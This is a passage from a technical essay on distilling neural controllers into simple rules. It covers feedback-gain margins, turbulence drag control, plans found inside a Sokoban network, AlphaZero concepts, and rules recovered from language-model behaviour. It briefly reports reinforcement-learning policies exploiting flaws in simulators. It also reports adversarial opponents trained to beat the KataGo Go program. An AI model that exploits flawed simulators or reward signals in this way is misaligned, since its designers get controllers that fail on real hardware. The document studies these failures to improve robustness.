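A distilled rule implicitly depends on the readings keeping the same relation to the state of the plant and the actions keeping the same effect. A worn valve, a misplaced sensor or a faster flow can break either condition. Sometimes new constants are enough to fix the rule, as when Garnier's coding agents adapted their film rule to ten jets, but other changes require a different formula.

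### A weaker or stronger actuator

To see how much change a rule can tolerate, give the scalar plant from the first section an actuator of strength b:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + bu(t).

So far b has been 1. Under the rule u = −1.2x, the closed loop is

x(t+1) = 1.2(1 − b)x(t),

and x shrinks only if 1.2(1 − b) lies between −1 and 1. The strength b must therefore stay between 0.167 and 1.833. Below this range the push is too weak to cancel the plant's growth. Above it, each push overshoots the target by more than the error it was correcting.

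For a rule of the form u = −kx, the product bk has to lie between 0.2 and 2.2. The strongest actuator the rule tolerates is therefore 11 times as strong as the weakest, and the gain k sets where that range lies. With k = 0.5, it runs from b = 0.4 to b = 4.4. A designer might choose k = 0.3 to save effort, but then control fails once the actuator loses a third of its strength.

Opposition control also becomes less effective beyond a certain blowing amplitude, according to work cited in *Development and control of Görtler vortices in the SD-2 serpentine diffuser* (2026).

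These margins assume that the actuator can deliver any u the rule outputs. If u can't exceed 1.5, the controller can hold x only up to 7.5b, so halving the actuator's strength b shrinks the region of attraction from 7.5 to 3.75. Tests that start near the target wouldn't reveal this loss, because x still returns to the target from there.

### A later effect

Now let b be 1 again, but suppose that each push takes effect one step late:

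x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−1).

Solutions of the form λᵗ satisfy λ² − 1.2λ + k = 0. Both roots have magnitude below 1 only when k is between 0.2 and 1. At k = 1.2 their magnitude is √1.2, or about 1.095, so the swings grow by almost 10% per step. Starting from 1, with no earlier push still to take effect, x goes through 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26 and 2.26. Without the delay, the same rule would have brought x to 0 in one step.

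Longer delays leave even less room:

| Delay, in steps | Gains k that stabilise the plant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 or more | none |

The rule needs only a smaller constant to handle a delay of up to four steps. At five steps, no constant works, and the rule needs another term.

That term can also help with shorter delays. For a delay of one step, the controller can predict the next state from its own last push and act on the prediction:

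u(t) = −1.2[1.2x(t) + u(t−1)] = −1.44x(t) − 1.2u(t−1).

This brings x to 0 in two steps. But if someone replaces the slow valve with a fast one and the delay disappears, the same rule more than doubles the size of x at each step. The plain rule with k = 0.5 is slower but works with a delay of zero, one or two steps. An engineer who doesn't know the exact delay may be better off with the plain rule.

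### Noisy, drifting and misplaced sensors

A sensor that reads c times the true value changes the rule to u = −1.2cx. The factor c has the same effect on the loop as b, so stability depends only on their product. This is why Park and Choi could correct for weaker readings by rescaling.

A constant error d doesn't make the linear loop unstable, but x settles at −1.2d instead of 0. With the lower gain of 0.3, x settles at −3d, so a drifting sensor does more harm when the gain is low. However, a low gain reduces the effect of random noise. If each reading has an independent error of typical size σ, x fluctuates by about 1.2σ when k is 1.2 and by 0.7σ when k is 0.5.

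*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) describes an extracted rule that controls a cylinder using only the lift force. Random noise as large as 59% of the lift signal's natural scale reduced the rule's benefit by 0.20 percentage points, or about 5%. The test used eight pairs of starting conditions and 200 control steps. It doesn't show how well the rule would work under a steady drift.

Moving a sensor can be worse than adding noise, especially when the flow carries a pattern past it. Suppose a wave travels along the wall and the controller blows against it, but the blowing is out of phase by an angle φ. The part of the blowing that opposes the wave is proportional to cos φ. An error of a sixth of a wavelength in the sensor's position halves that part, an error of a quarter removes it, and an error of half a wavelength makes the blowing reinforce the wave. A delay has the same effect,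 because the wave keeps moving before the controller responds. Placing the sensor upstream can cancel the delay, but a given distance works for only one wave speed.

Simulations show how much this timing matters. *Coupled dynamics of wall pressure and transpiration* cites results in which changing only the phase of opposition control either raised the largest achievable drag reduction or increased the drag significantly. In *Linear instability and resonance effects in large-scale opposition flow control*, the sensors were much farther from the wall, where an experiment might be able to place them, and the controller opposed only large eddies. It created a virtual wall, as ordinary opposition control does, but drag rose substantially. Rollers that spanned the channel appeared near the wall when the control lagged behind the sensed flow, and slanted waves replaced them when it led. The cylinder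 in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* was less sensitive to timing, since the benefit of control varied smoothly with phase.

Opposition control also fails when its sensors are 30 wall units above the wall. *Drag-reduction strategies in wall-bounded turbulent flows using deep reinforcement learning* attributes this to readings that no longer identify the structures near the wall. That test kept the rule's weight at 1 for every height, so an unsuitable weight may have contributed to the failure. But new constants can't always make up for a worse reading. When Zhou and colleagues moved their network's sensors from 15 to 20 wall units above the wall and retrained it, drag reduction fell from 30.4% to 24.9%.

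### Turbulence at higher Reynolds numbers

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network at each of three Reynolds numbers, so the decline in their results doesn't come from reusing weights trained at a different Reynolds number. The table gives the drag reduction and, after the slash, what remains after subtracting the ideal power used for blowing. The second number follows from their reported ratios of power saved to power used.

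| Friction Reynolds number | Opposition control | Network |
|---|---|---|
| about 180 | 24.0% / 23.1% | 35.6% / 34.2% |
| about 550 | 22.0% / 20.1% | 30.4% / 28.1% |
| about 1000 | 18.5% / 16.5% | 27.7% / 21.8% |

The network's net advantage falls from about 11 percentage points to 5. At the highest Reynolds number it saves only 4.7 units of power for each unit it uses, compared with 9.2 for opposition control. These networks could blow at up to three times the friction velocity. When the limit was the friction velocity itself, the network at a Reynolds number of 550 did slightly worse than opposition control, at 20.8%.

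The decline comes mainly from large structures farther from the wall. These strengthen and weaken the small eddies near the wall, an effect called *amplitude modulation*. Zhou and colleagues found that the virtual wall blocks the velocity that the large structures add directly, but not the modulation. Under large regions of fast fluid, clusters of strong small eddies still carry momentum through the virtual wall. The average stress remaining at the virtual wall is ten times as high at a Reynolds number of 1000 as at 180.

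The form of the control stayed the same despite these changes. At every Reynolds number the networks applied blowing under fast fluid and suction under slow fluid, and at 1000 the correlation between the blowing and the streamwise velocity was 0.71. The weights also transferred well in one direction. The network trained at 1000 reduced drag by 28.9% at 550, only 1.5 percentage points less than the network trained at 550. Zhou and colleagues don't report the reverse test, from an easier flow to a harder one.

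If old weights do almost as well as new ones, retuning won't recover much of the lost benefit, but better inputs might. At a friction Reynolds number of 1000, each action depends on a patch of flow roughly 73 by 36 wall units, while the large structures are around 1000 wall units wide. A controller that also measured the average speed over a wider area might detect a large fast region and respond more strongly beneath it, though nobody has shown that this would work.

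Changing the geometry can make a rule less effective, as can raising the Reynolds number. *Opposition control applied to turbulent wings* (2024) reports that opposition control reduces friction on a simulated wing significantly less where the pressure rises more steeply along the surface.

### Training on several flows

In *Robust active flow control over a range of Reynolds numbers*, Tang, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained one network to control four jets on a cylinder at Reynolds numbers of 100, 200, 300 and 400. The network reduced drag by 5.7%, 21.6%, 32.7% and 38.7% respectively. It also reduced drag at Reynolds numbers between 60 and 400 that it wasn't trained on. These Reynolds numbers are based on the cylinder's diameter and can't be compared with those for the channel.

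Training across the whole range made the general network slightly less effective at the lower end. An earlier network with two jets, trained only at 100, had reduced drag there by about 8%. But varied training helped at 400, where networks trained only at that value, with the same four jets, achieved a similar average drag but left large oscillations that the general network mostly suppressed.

The tests stayed in or near the training range, and the flow was two-dimensional. Jagtap warns that controllers trained in two dimensions may exploit regular vortex shedding that doesn't occur in three. The result still suggests distilling a rule from states at several Reynolds numbers, because a rule fitted at one could drop a term that the network uses only at another.

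### How often the controller can act

The shear-stress law that Lee, Kim and Choi derived in 1998 assumes that blowing responds almost at once. *Assessment of suboptimal control for drag reduction in turbulent channel flow* reports tests of this law and its wall-pressure counterpart with different blowing amplitudes and time intervals at a friction Reynolds number of 100. The best interval was about 1 wall unit of time, and the interval had to stay below about 100.

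In air, these limits require very frequent updates. If the friction velocity is 1 metre per second, which is typical for air flowing at about 20 metres per second, one wall unit of time is 15 microseconds. The law would work best if it updated that often, and it would need to update at least every 1.5 milliseconds.

In a wind-tunnel experiment at that speed, the controller acted much more slowly. Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, trained a network directly on air flowing down a ramp, where the stream tends to separate from the surface and reverse. The network read one wall-shear sensor and opened or closed three air valves together every 6 milliseconds, or about 400 wall units of time. This is far too slow for the shear-stress law but was fast enough for the larger motions involved in separation.

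The network had to learn how late its actions took effect. In one version, training credited each action with all later rewards, discounted over time. In a second version, it counted only the next four rewards, covering 24 milliseconds, which is about how long the flow takes to respond. The second version settled on a stable strategy within about 20 episodes, or two minutes of recorded flow, while the first was still fluctuating after 500 episodes.

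The successful network kept the valves closed most of the time. At its sensor, the air flowed forwards about 53% of the time, compared with 51% under the best periodic forcing and 40% under standard forcing. The network had this small advantage over the best periodic forcing only at that sensor. Periodic forcing did better upstream, and the two were nearly equal farther downstream.

The effect of opening a valve also depended on how often the valves opened. A flow controller fixed the total air supply, so valves that opened an eighth of the time released about four times as much air per open millisecond as valves that opened half the time. A rule distilled from this network would therefore depend on an air supply that is not in its formula. Avdiiv and colleagues ran the tunnel at one wind speed, so the range of wind speeds over which such a rule would work is unknown.

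A controller may perform well under fixed conditions without needing its sensors. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained controllers to rotate a cylinder in a water channel. The controllers reduced drag by 32.4%, and replaying their recorded actions without feedback reduced it by 32.1%. The channel settled for a minute before each run, so the replays started from similar conditions. Repeating the comparison at a different water speed would show whether feedback helps when the speed changes.

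### When the simulator is wrong

A simulation can have the wrong actuator effect from the start. Jagtap warns that reinforcement learning will exploit such an error if it consistently raises the reward. For instance, a solver that damps small motions too strongly makes the flow look easier to control than it is. In the scalar plant, this corresponds to a simulated b that is too high. A rule with k = 0.3 that works in a simulation with b = 1 fails on hardware with b = 0.6.

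Such errors can arise in more ways in high-speed flow. A shock is an almost instantaneous jump in pressure, and some solvers smear it over several grid cells or make it oscillate artificially. The network may then learn to damp an oscillation that exists only in the simulation. Jagtap recommends repeating the tests used to explain a controller, first on a more accurate solver and eventually in experiments.

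Learned simulators pose the same risk. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) suggests that driving policies may have exploited subtle flaws in the most flexible vehicle models, which would explain why those policies were less robust in a more accurate simulation. It proposes retraining the vehicle model on states that the policy reaches, much as DAgger retrains a rule on states that the rule reaches.

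Checks with a second solver or a finer grid are useful but limited. Zhou and colleagues doubled the resolution along and across the flow and found the same drag reduction, so grid spacing probably didn't cause the result. But their finer simulation still let the wall blow wherever and however the network specified, so it couldn't reveal problems that might arise with real jets.

### Rules written without units

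Jagtap proposes building controllers that use non-dimensional inputs or named physical quantities, such as the position of a shock relative to the length of the wing. A rule that responds to the shock's position may still work after a change of speed moves the shock past a fixed pressure sensor. But the controller can't respond to anything those quantities leave out.

When a rule is written in non-dimensional form, an engineer can calculate how to adjust the hardware for a new flow. In opposition control, for example, the sensors belong at 15 wall units, which is 0.225 millimetres in the airflow described above. If the friction velocity doubles, one wall unit of length becomes half as long, so a sensor left in place is now at 30 wall units, where the rule fails. One wall unit of time becomes a quarter as long, so a valve delay of 2 units becomes 8. To return to the original values in wall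 units, the engineer has to halve the sensor's distance from the wall and cut the valve delay to a quarter.

There is some evidence that a non-dimensional set-up helps networks too. *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a cylinder controller with 12 pressure sensors that reduced drag by 18.4% at a Reynolds number of 120. The paper also reports tests of the controller's robustness to noise and to changes in Reynolds number, and attributes part of that robustness to the non-dimensional set-up.

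Rescaling a rule into non-dimensional form corrects for a change of size, speed or fluid only when the resulting flow is the same apart from scale. It can't remove a change in the Reynolds number, which is already non-dimensional. The results for channel flow get worse as the Reynolds number rises, even with every sensor at the same height in wall units.

### Does a simple rule transfer better than its network?

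A short rule has fewer constants that can depend on accidents of the training conditions, and an engineer can calculate its margins, rescale it and retune it with a few runs. But a network can use extra readings to detect which conditions it is in, and a short rule may have lost that ability. The rule will transfer better or worse than the network only if the two behave differently outside the data used to fit the rule.

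In the scalar example, either the linear rule or the network can perform better. With b = 1 and no limit on the push, the linear rule controls x = 8 and the network does not. With b = 2, both overshoot near the target. The linear rule's swings keep growing by a fifth at every step, while the network's settle at about 0.66 on either side of the target because its output levels off, a feature that the simplification removed.

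*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced PROPEL, reports that a trained network crashed significantly more often than PROPEL's programs on racing tracks not used in training. The paper's decision trees generally did better than the network but worse than the programs, which still left "much room for improvement".

However, the networks in such comparisons often had disadvantages unrelated to their form. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* re-examined experiments from four papers in which programs had transferred better. Networks transferred just as well after simple changes to their training, such as a smaller architecture, the same few inputs as the programs, and a reward that allowed cautious driving. The programs' advantage seems to have come largely from fewer inputs and safer behaviour. Distillation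 may encourage both, but a network can also have them without it.

The decisive comparison for turbulence is still missing. A fair test would run both Sonoda's streamwise switch and one of the original networks at friction Reynolds numbers of 550 and 1000, keeping the switch's constants fixed in wall units.

### Keeping a rule within its range

An engineer should state the operating range along with the rule. Jagtap asks anyone claiming transfer to state what changed and over what range. He also recommends tests with noise and delay, and tests close to boundaries where the flow changes qualitatively, since failures there are the most serious. For the scalar rule, the engineer might write "x between −3 and 3, actuator strength between 0.5 and 1.5, no delay, pushes up to 1.5". Each of these conditions needs a test, and so do the worst combinations.

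Monitoring the readings catches some departures from this range. The monitor should check how the sensors' readings relate as well as checking each sensor separately. If the second sensor normally reads twice the first, readings of 1 and 0 are suspicious even though each value is ordinary on its own. But the readings can look normal while the actuator wears out. If b falls from 1 to 0.3, x still returns to its target, but more slowly.

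The monitor therefore also has to compare each action with its result. If the plant's growth factor is known to be 1.2, the strength of the actuator over a recent stretch of time is approximately

b ≈ Σ u(t)[x(t+1) − 1.2x(t)] / Σ u(t)².

When the controller is working well, u is small and random disturbances can make this estimate unreliable. The growth factor may also have changed, which creates a second difficulty. Suppose it rises to 1.8 while b rises to 1.5. Under u = −1.2x, x still reaches 0 in one step, so the change doesn't appear in ordinary records. But with pushes limited to 1.5, the controller can now recover only from x up to about 2.8 instead of 7.5. Adding small random test pushes lets the monitor estimate the growth factor and b separately.

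The response depends on how quickly the plant can fail. If there is time, the engineer can retune the constants, and fit a new formula only if no constants work. The engineer must repeat the closed-loop tests after either change. If there isn't time, a backup has to take over. For high-speed flight, Jagtap proposes a classical controller that can override the learned one near dangerous limits. The handover must come early enough, because the backup usually has the same actuators. If b has fallen to 0.5, no controller limited to pushes of 1.5 can bring the scalar plant back from beyond 3.75, so an alarm set at 5 would come too late.

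## Have game-playing agents been reduced to rules?

Researchers have only partly reduced game-playing agents to rules. They have found plans inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and they have taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from the program AlphaZero, but neither effort produced a short rule that could replace the agent. Bastani and colleagues distilled a decision tree that played Pong perfectly, but Pong is an easier case because a good paddle move depends mostly on where the ball is and where it is heading. In Sokoban, chess and Go, the value of a move can depend on something far across the board or many moves later.

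### Why nearby readings are not enough

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Suppose two levels look the same within three squares of a box. In one, the corridor to the right is the only way to a target. In the other, the corridor ends in a wall five squares away, and a box pushed into it can never come out. A rule that uses only the squares within that three-square range gives the same action in both levels, so it is wrong in at least one.

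As in channel flow, the rules of Sokoban are the same everywhere, and what happens to a square next depends only on its neighbours. But the best action can still depend on distant squares. In the linear plants that Bamieh and colleagues studied, distant readings hardly matter, whereas in Sokoban a wall at the far end of a corridor can matter as much as one beside the box. Mistakes also do more damage in Sokoban. Opposition control still worked with most of the channel wall inactive, but a Sokoban player can't get most of the pushes wrong and still solve the puzzle.

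A local rule can still work if the agent applies it many times before each move and stores the results. A rule that reads only neighbouring squares can carry information n squares in n rounds.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with three layers, each run three times before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and carries them over to the next move. The training was model-free, meaning the network was given no separate model for predicting the results of its moves.

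Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent's later moves can be predicted from the stored numbers. For each square, they predicted the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each answer is one of the four directions or "never". They used *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of the square's 32 numbers for each possible answer and choose the answer with the largest sum. These probes predicted far better than probes given only the board. Adding the numbers from the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

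A network can contain information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans to test whether the agent used them. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the stored numbers on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction leading along it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

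| Edit | Success, depending on the layer | Success with random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| Box's route | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The plans therefore influence the agent's moves, although the disturbance from a random pattern is sometimes enough to make it take the longer route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read much of the planning method from the weights of a similar network. They found that they could do without probes, because many of its 96 *channels* (a channel is one stored number per square) hold the plan directly. A high value in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds the plan roughly as follows:

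1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Filters that cover 3 by 3 squares extend each mark by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters that continue straight are stronger than those that turn.
3. Walls produce negative values. The filters carry these back along the path, which weakens it and lets another route grow.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

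To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. To test the third step, they made negative values positive where a path had been about to weaken. The path then survived in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the channels for imminent ones.

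The account also correctly predicted that the network would sometimes prefer a longer route. None of the four steps measures a route's length, so short routes should win only because their two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing, it chose the shorter. Someone who watched the agent only on ordinary levels could easily conclude that it prefers short routes, but that rule would wrongly predict the first result.

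### How local is the Sokoban rule?

The extending, pruning and choosing steps are largely a local rule applied repeatedly. The network applies the same small filters at every square, just as the turbulence controllers applied the same weights at every wall point, and it runs its layers nine times per move. But the filters act on a stored plan as well as on the board. The network also pools information from the whole board, and a final stage turns the result into a single move. A 3-by-3 patch of the board therefore contains far too little information to predict what the agent will do.

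Extra rounds help the plan reach farther. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the stored plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute before it pushes a box.

The filters also work only over a limited range. The network was trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and its final stage fits only that size, so that stage was replaced for tests on larger boards. The modified network solved a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 but failed beyond that. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan fades as it gets longer. For example, if each extension multiplied the strength of a mark by 0.9, only 12% would be left after 20 squares. Making the filters 10% stronger would raise the factor to 0.99 and leave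 82%, while making them 20% stronger would raise it to 1.08 and the mark would grow nearly fivefold. In the real network, strengthening the relevant filters by 20% solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, but stronger settings could leave the plan stuck on a wrong path, with values changing chaotically.

Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and filters. The method is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all five networks had the same architecture.

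The account is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan. They also found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. A good next test would be to write the four steps as a program and let it play without the network. The program's score would show how much of the network's skill the account captures.

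### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a *tree search* uses the network to explore continuations and choose a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have.

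They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in a layer of the network. To find v, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same depth in a preferred and a worse continuation, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

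at every depth they compared. The preferred continuation then scores at least as high on the concept throughout. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has three activations, and the differences z⁺ − z⁻ in two comparisons are (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 1). Requiring a lead of at least 1, so that v can't be all zeros, gives v = (0.5, 0, 0). The first activation was higher in the preferred continuation both times. The other two were each higher in one comparison and lower in the other, so they get no weight.

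This method produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and then applied two filters:

- **Can another network learn it?** For each concept, they collected example positions in which v fits AlphaZero's choice. As a student they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the best moves. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some examples and tested it on others.
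- **Is it new to people?** They checked whether v could be rebuilt more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

Students trained on a concept's examples improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, which suggests that they learned something broader than one concept from the examples.

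Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
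| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Results rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because changes that vary this much between concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin.

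It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. Giving other grandmasters the same amount of practice with unrelated AlphaZero positions would help separate these explanations.

### Why a concept is less than a rule

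A concept vector takes AlphaZero's activations and returns a score, so it can't choose a move from a position by itself, as a rule would. Using it still requires the network to produce the activations and a search to generate continuations. The vector also doesn't determine how much weight the concept should get when it conflicts with another.

One puzzle shows why the search is hard to remove. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White sacrifices the queen four moves after the detour begins and gets the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. A player can easily remember the rule "provoke a weakness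 before you retreat", but can't tell from it when the detour is worth the extra move.

Schut and colleagues' method doesn't produce written descriptions of its concepts. The researchers describe this one as using tactical threats for longer-term and defensive aims, and warn that their words may not fully capture it. The example positions don't specify when to apply the idea either. They were selected because v fitted AlphaZero's choice there, so they can't be used to estimate how often v would fit in other positions. A grandmaster may well have learned when to apply the idea, but an engineer can't check a grandmaster's judgement line by line.

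### A weakness in strong Go programs

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, also combines a network with a search. It beats the best human players, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that was trained specifically to beat it and won nearly every game. The opponent steers the game towards a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo misjudges. The strategy is simple enough that a person learned it and won without a computer's help.

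KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. The table shows the results and gives the search size in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Opponent | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 4,096 | original | 973 of 1,000 |
| May 2023 | 1 | original | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023 | 600 | original | 0 of 400 |
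| December 2023 | 4,096 | retrained | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | retrained again | 56% |

The last two results come from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The added training enabled KataGo to defend against the original opponent, but new versions of the same strategy still beat it, even when it searched far more positions. Another opponent won by a different method, getting KataGo to give away two stones.

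A regularity can therefore hold in almost all ordinary games and still fail whenever an opponent wants it to. Suppose a distilled rule makes a fatal mistake in one position out of 10,000 and is used for 100 moves per game. It would meet such a position in only about 1% of ordinary games, but an opponent who knows how to reach one could win every game. A turbulent flow may also reach states where a rule fails, but no opponent is steering it towards them.

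DAgger improves a rule against earlier opponents by collecting the states the rule reaches against them, but a new opponent can lead the game into different states. A distilled Go rule would need tests against opponents trained to beat that particular rule, because it may have lost some of the network's weaknesses and gained new ones.

### Readable programs that play games

Language models can now write game-playing programs without copying a trained network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked models for strategies for three miniature Atari games, either as Python code or directly as the weights of a network. The models could write strategies as code before they could write them as weights. This is unsurprising, since the network has about 20,000 weights, while one line of code can make the player move away from an approaching object.

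In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model wrote Python programs as complete strategies for 16 one-player text games, revising each up to 256 times. Compared with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, the programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. Running them cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640. This is the closest recent case of a program matching a strong agent, but the comparison used only five GPT-5.2 runs per game. The programs also weren't distilled from GPT-5.2, so they don't explain how it plays.

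*AutoHarness* left two-player games out of this test because a complete strategy is much harder to write for them. A player has to reason about the opponent's replies, which often requires a search during the game. One alternative is to write the rules of the game as a readable program and let an ordinary search choose the moves. A reader can then check what the program assumes about the game, but the choice of a particular move may still depend on thousands of continuations.

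Even the readable part needs testing under strong play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examined programs of this kind and found that accurately predicting the results of random moves doesn't guarantee good play. If a game has a special capture that occurs once in 10,000 random moves, a program that omits it would still be 99.99% accurate on random play. But a strong opponent might aim for that capture in every game, and a search that relies on the program would never include it.

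## Can a language model's behaviour be written down as rules?

The language models that write game-playing programs are controllers too. A language model reads text and adds to it one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text so far is its sensor reading and the next token is its action. An *agent* is a language model that can also call software tools, such as a database search or a payment. The results go back into the text the model reads, so its actions affect its later sensor readings.

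Researchers have tried to capture a language model's behaviour in written principles, in descriptions of the network's internal steps, and in ordinary code. Code has worked best, but mainly for narrow, repetitive tasks.

No rule can match a language model perfectly if the model chooses its tokens partly at random, as most do. Suppose a model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20%. A rule that always answers A matches the model 80% of the time, while two runs of the model match each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

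### Principles recovered from choices

Developers train many language models on *preference data*, which consist of pairs of answers to the same question and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to compress such data into a few written principles, which they call a constitution. They look for the constitution c that maximises

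agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c,

where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two choices match. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Show a language model one pair and the preferred answer, and have it propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Do this for every pair.
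2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. Have the model apply each principle to each pair. It picks one of the two answers or marks the principle as not relevant.
4. Drop principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs.
5. Rank the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones, and keep the top n, usually five.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. A principle that is relevant to 40 of them and correct on 28 scores 28 − 12 = 16. A principle that is relevant to 8 and correct on all of them scores 8, but the algorithm drops it because it is too rarely relevant. The constitution therefore describes broad tendencies and can miss an exact rule for unusual cases.

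Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between pairs of responses. They had GPT-4o write each constitution from 65 pairs, then tested it on 65 others. They also reversed all the labels to see whether written principles could make a model choose responses it would normally reject.

| Labels | Model making the choices | Agreement with a constitution | Agreement without one |
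|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 68% | 73% |
| Original | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67% | 65% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 66% | 27% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39% | 36% |

The original labels hardly test the constitution, because GPT-4o already tends to prefer the answers that people prefer. The reversed labels are a better test, and the constitution's five principles raise GPT-4o's agreement with them from 27% to 66%. But simply reversing each of GPT-4o's unaided choices does slightly better, at 72%.

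GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on the reversed labels when given the same constitutions that worked for GPT-4o. A principle such as "select the more polite output" isn't a complete rule, because a model still has to decide which output is more polite. An engineer who replaces a network with such a rule still needs a network to interpret it.

The principles can still reveal biases in the data. In Chatbot Arena, a large collection of users' choices between answers, a principle that favours overly long answers was relevant to 97% of the pairs and matched the user's choice in about 57% of those. Users may have wanted more information, which usually takes more words, rather than length itself. As with the two sensors that always agreed, the data can't distinguish these two preferences. Asking people to compare a padded answer with a shorter one that contains the same information would separate them.

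These constitutions also describe whoever made the choices, mostly people in these experiments. A model trained on those choices may have learned something else, so an engineer would have to run the algorithm on the model's own choices to describe the model.

### Many small rules for arithmetic

Arithmetic already has a short, exact rule, so it looks like a much easier case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule inside four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, and instead found a large collection of narrow rules.

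They first located the parts of the network that do the arithmetic. While the model processed a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer much less likely, the part mattered. A few components copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, and the later layers produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough to get most answers right.

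Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If three other neurons raise the scores of even numbers, numbers ending in 8, and numbers between 140 and 160, then 158 is the only number whose score all four raise. The model gives the right answer even though no single neuron identifies it.

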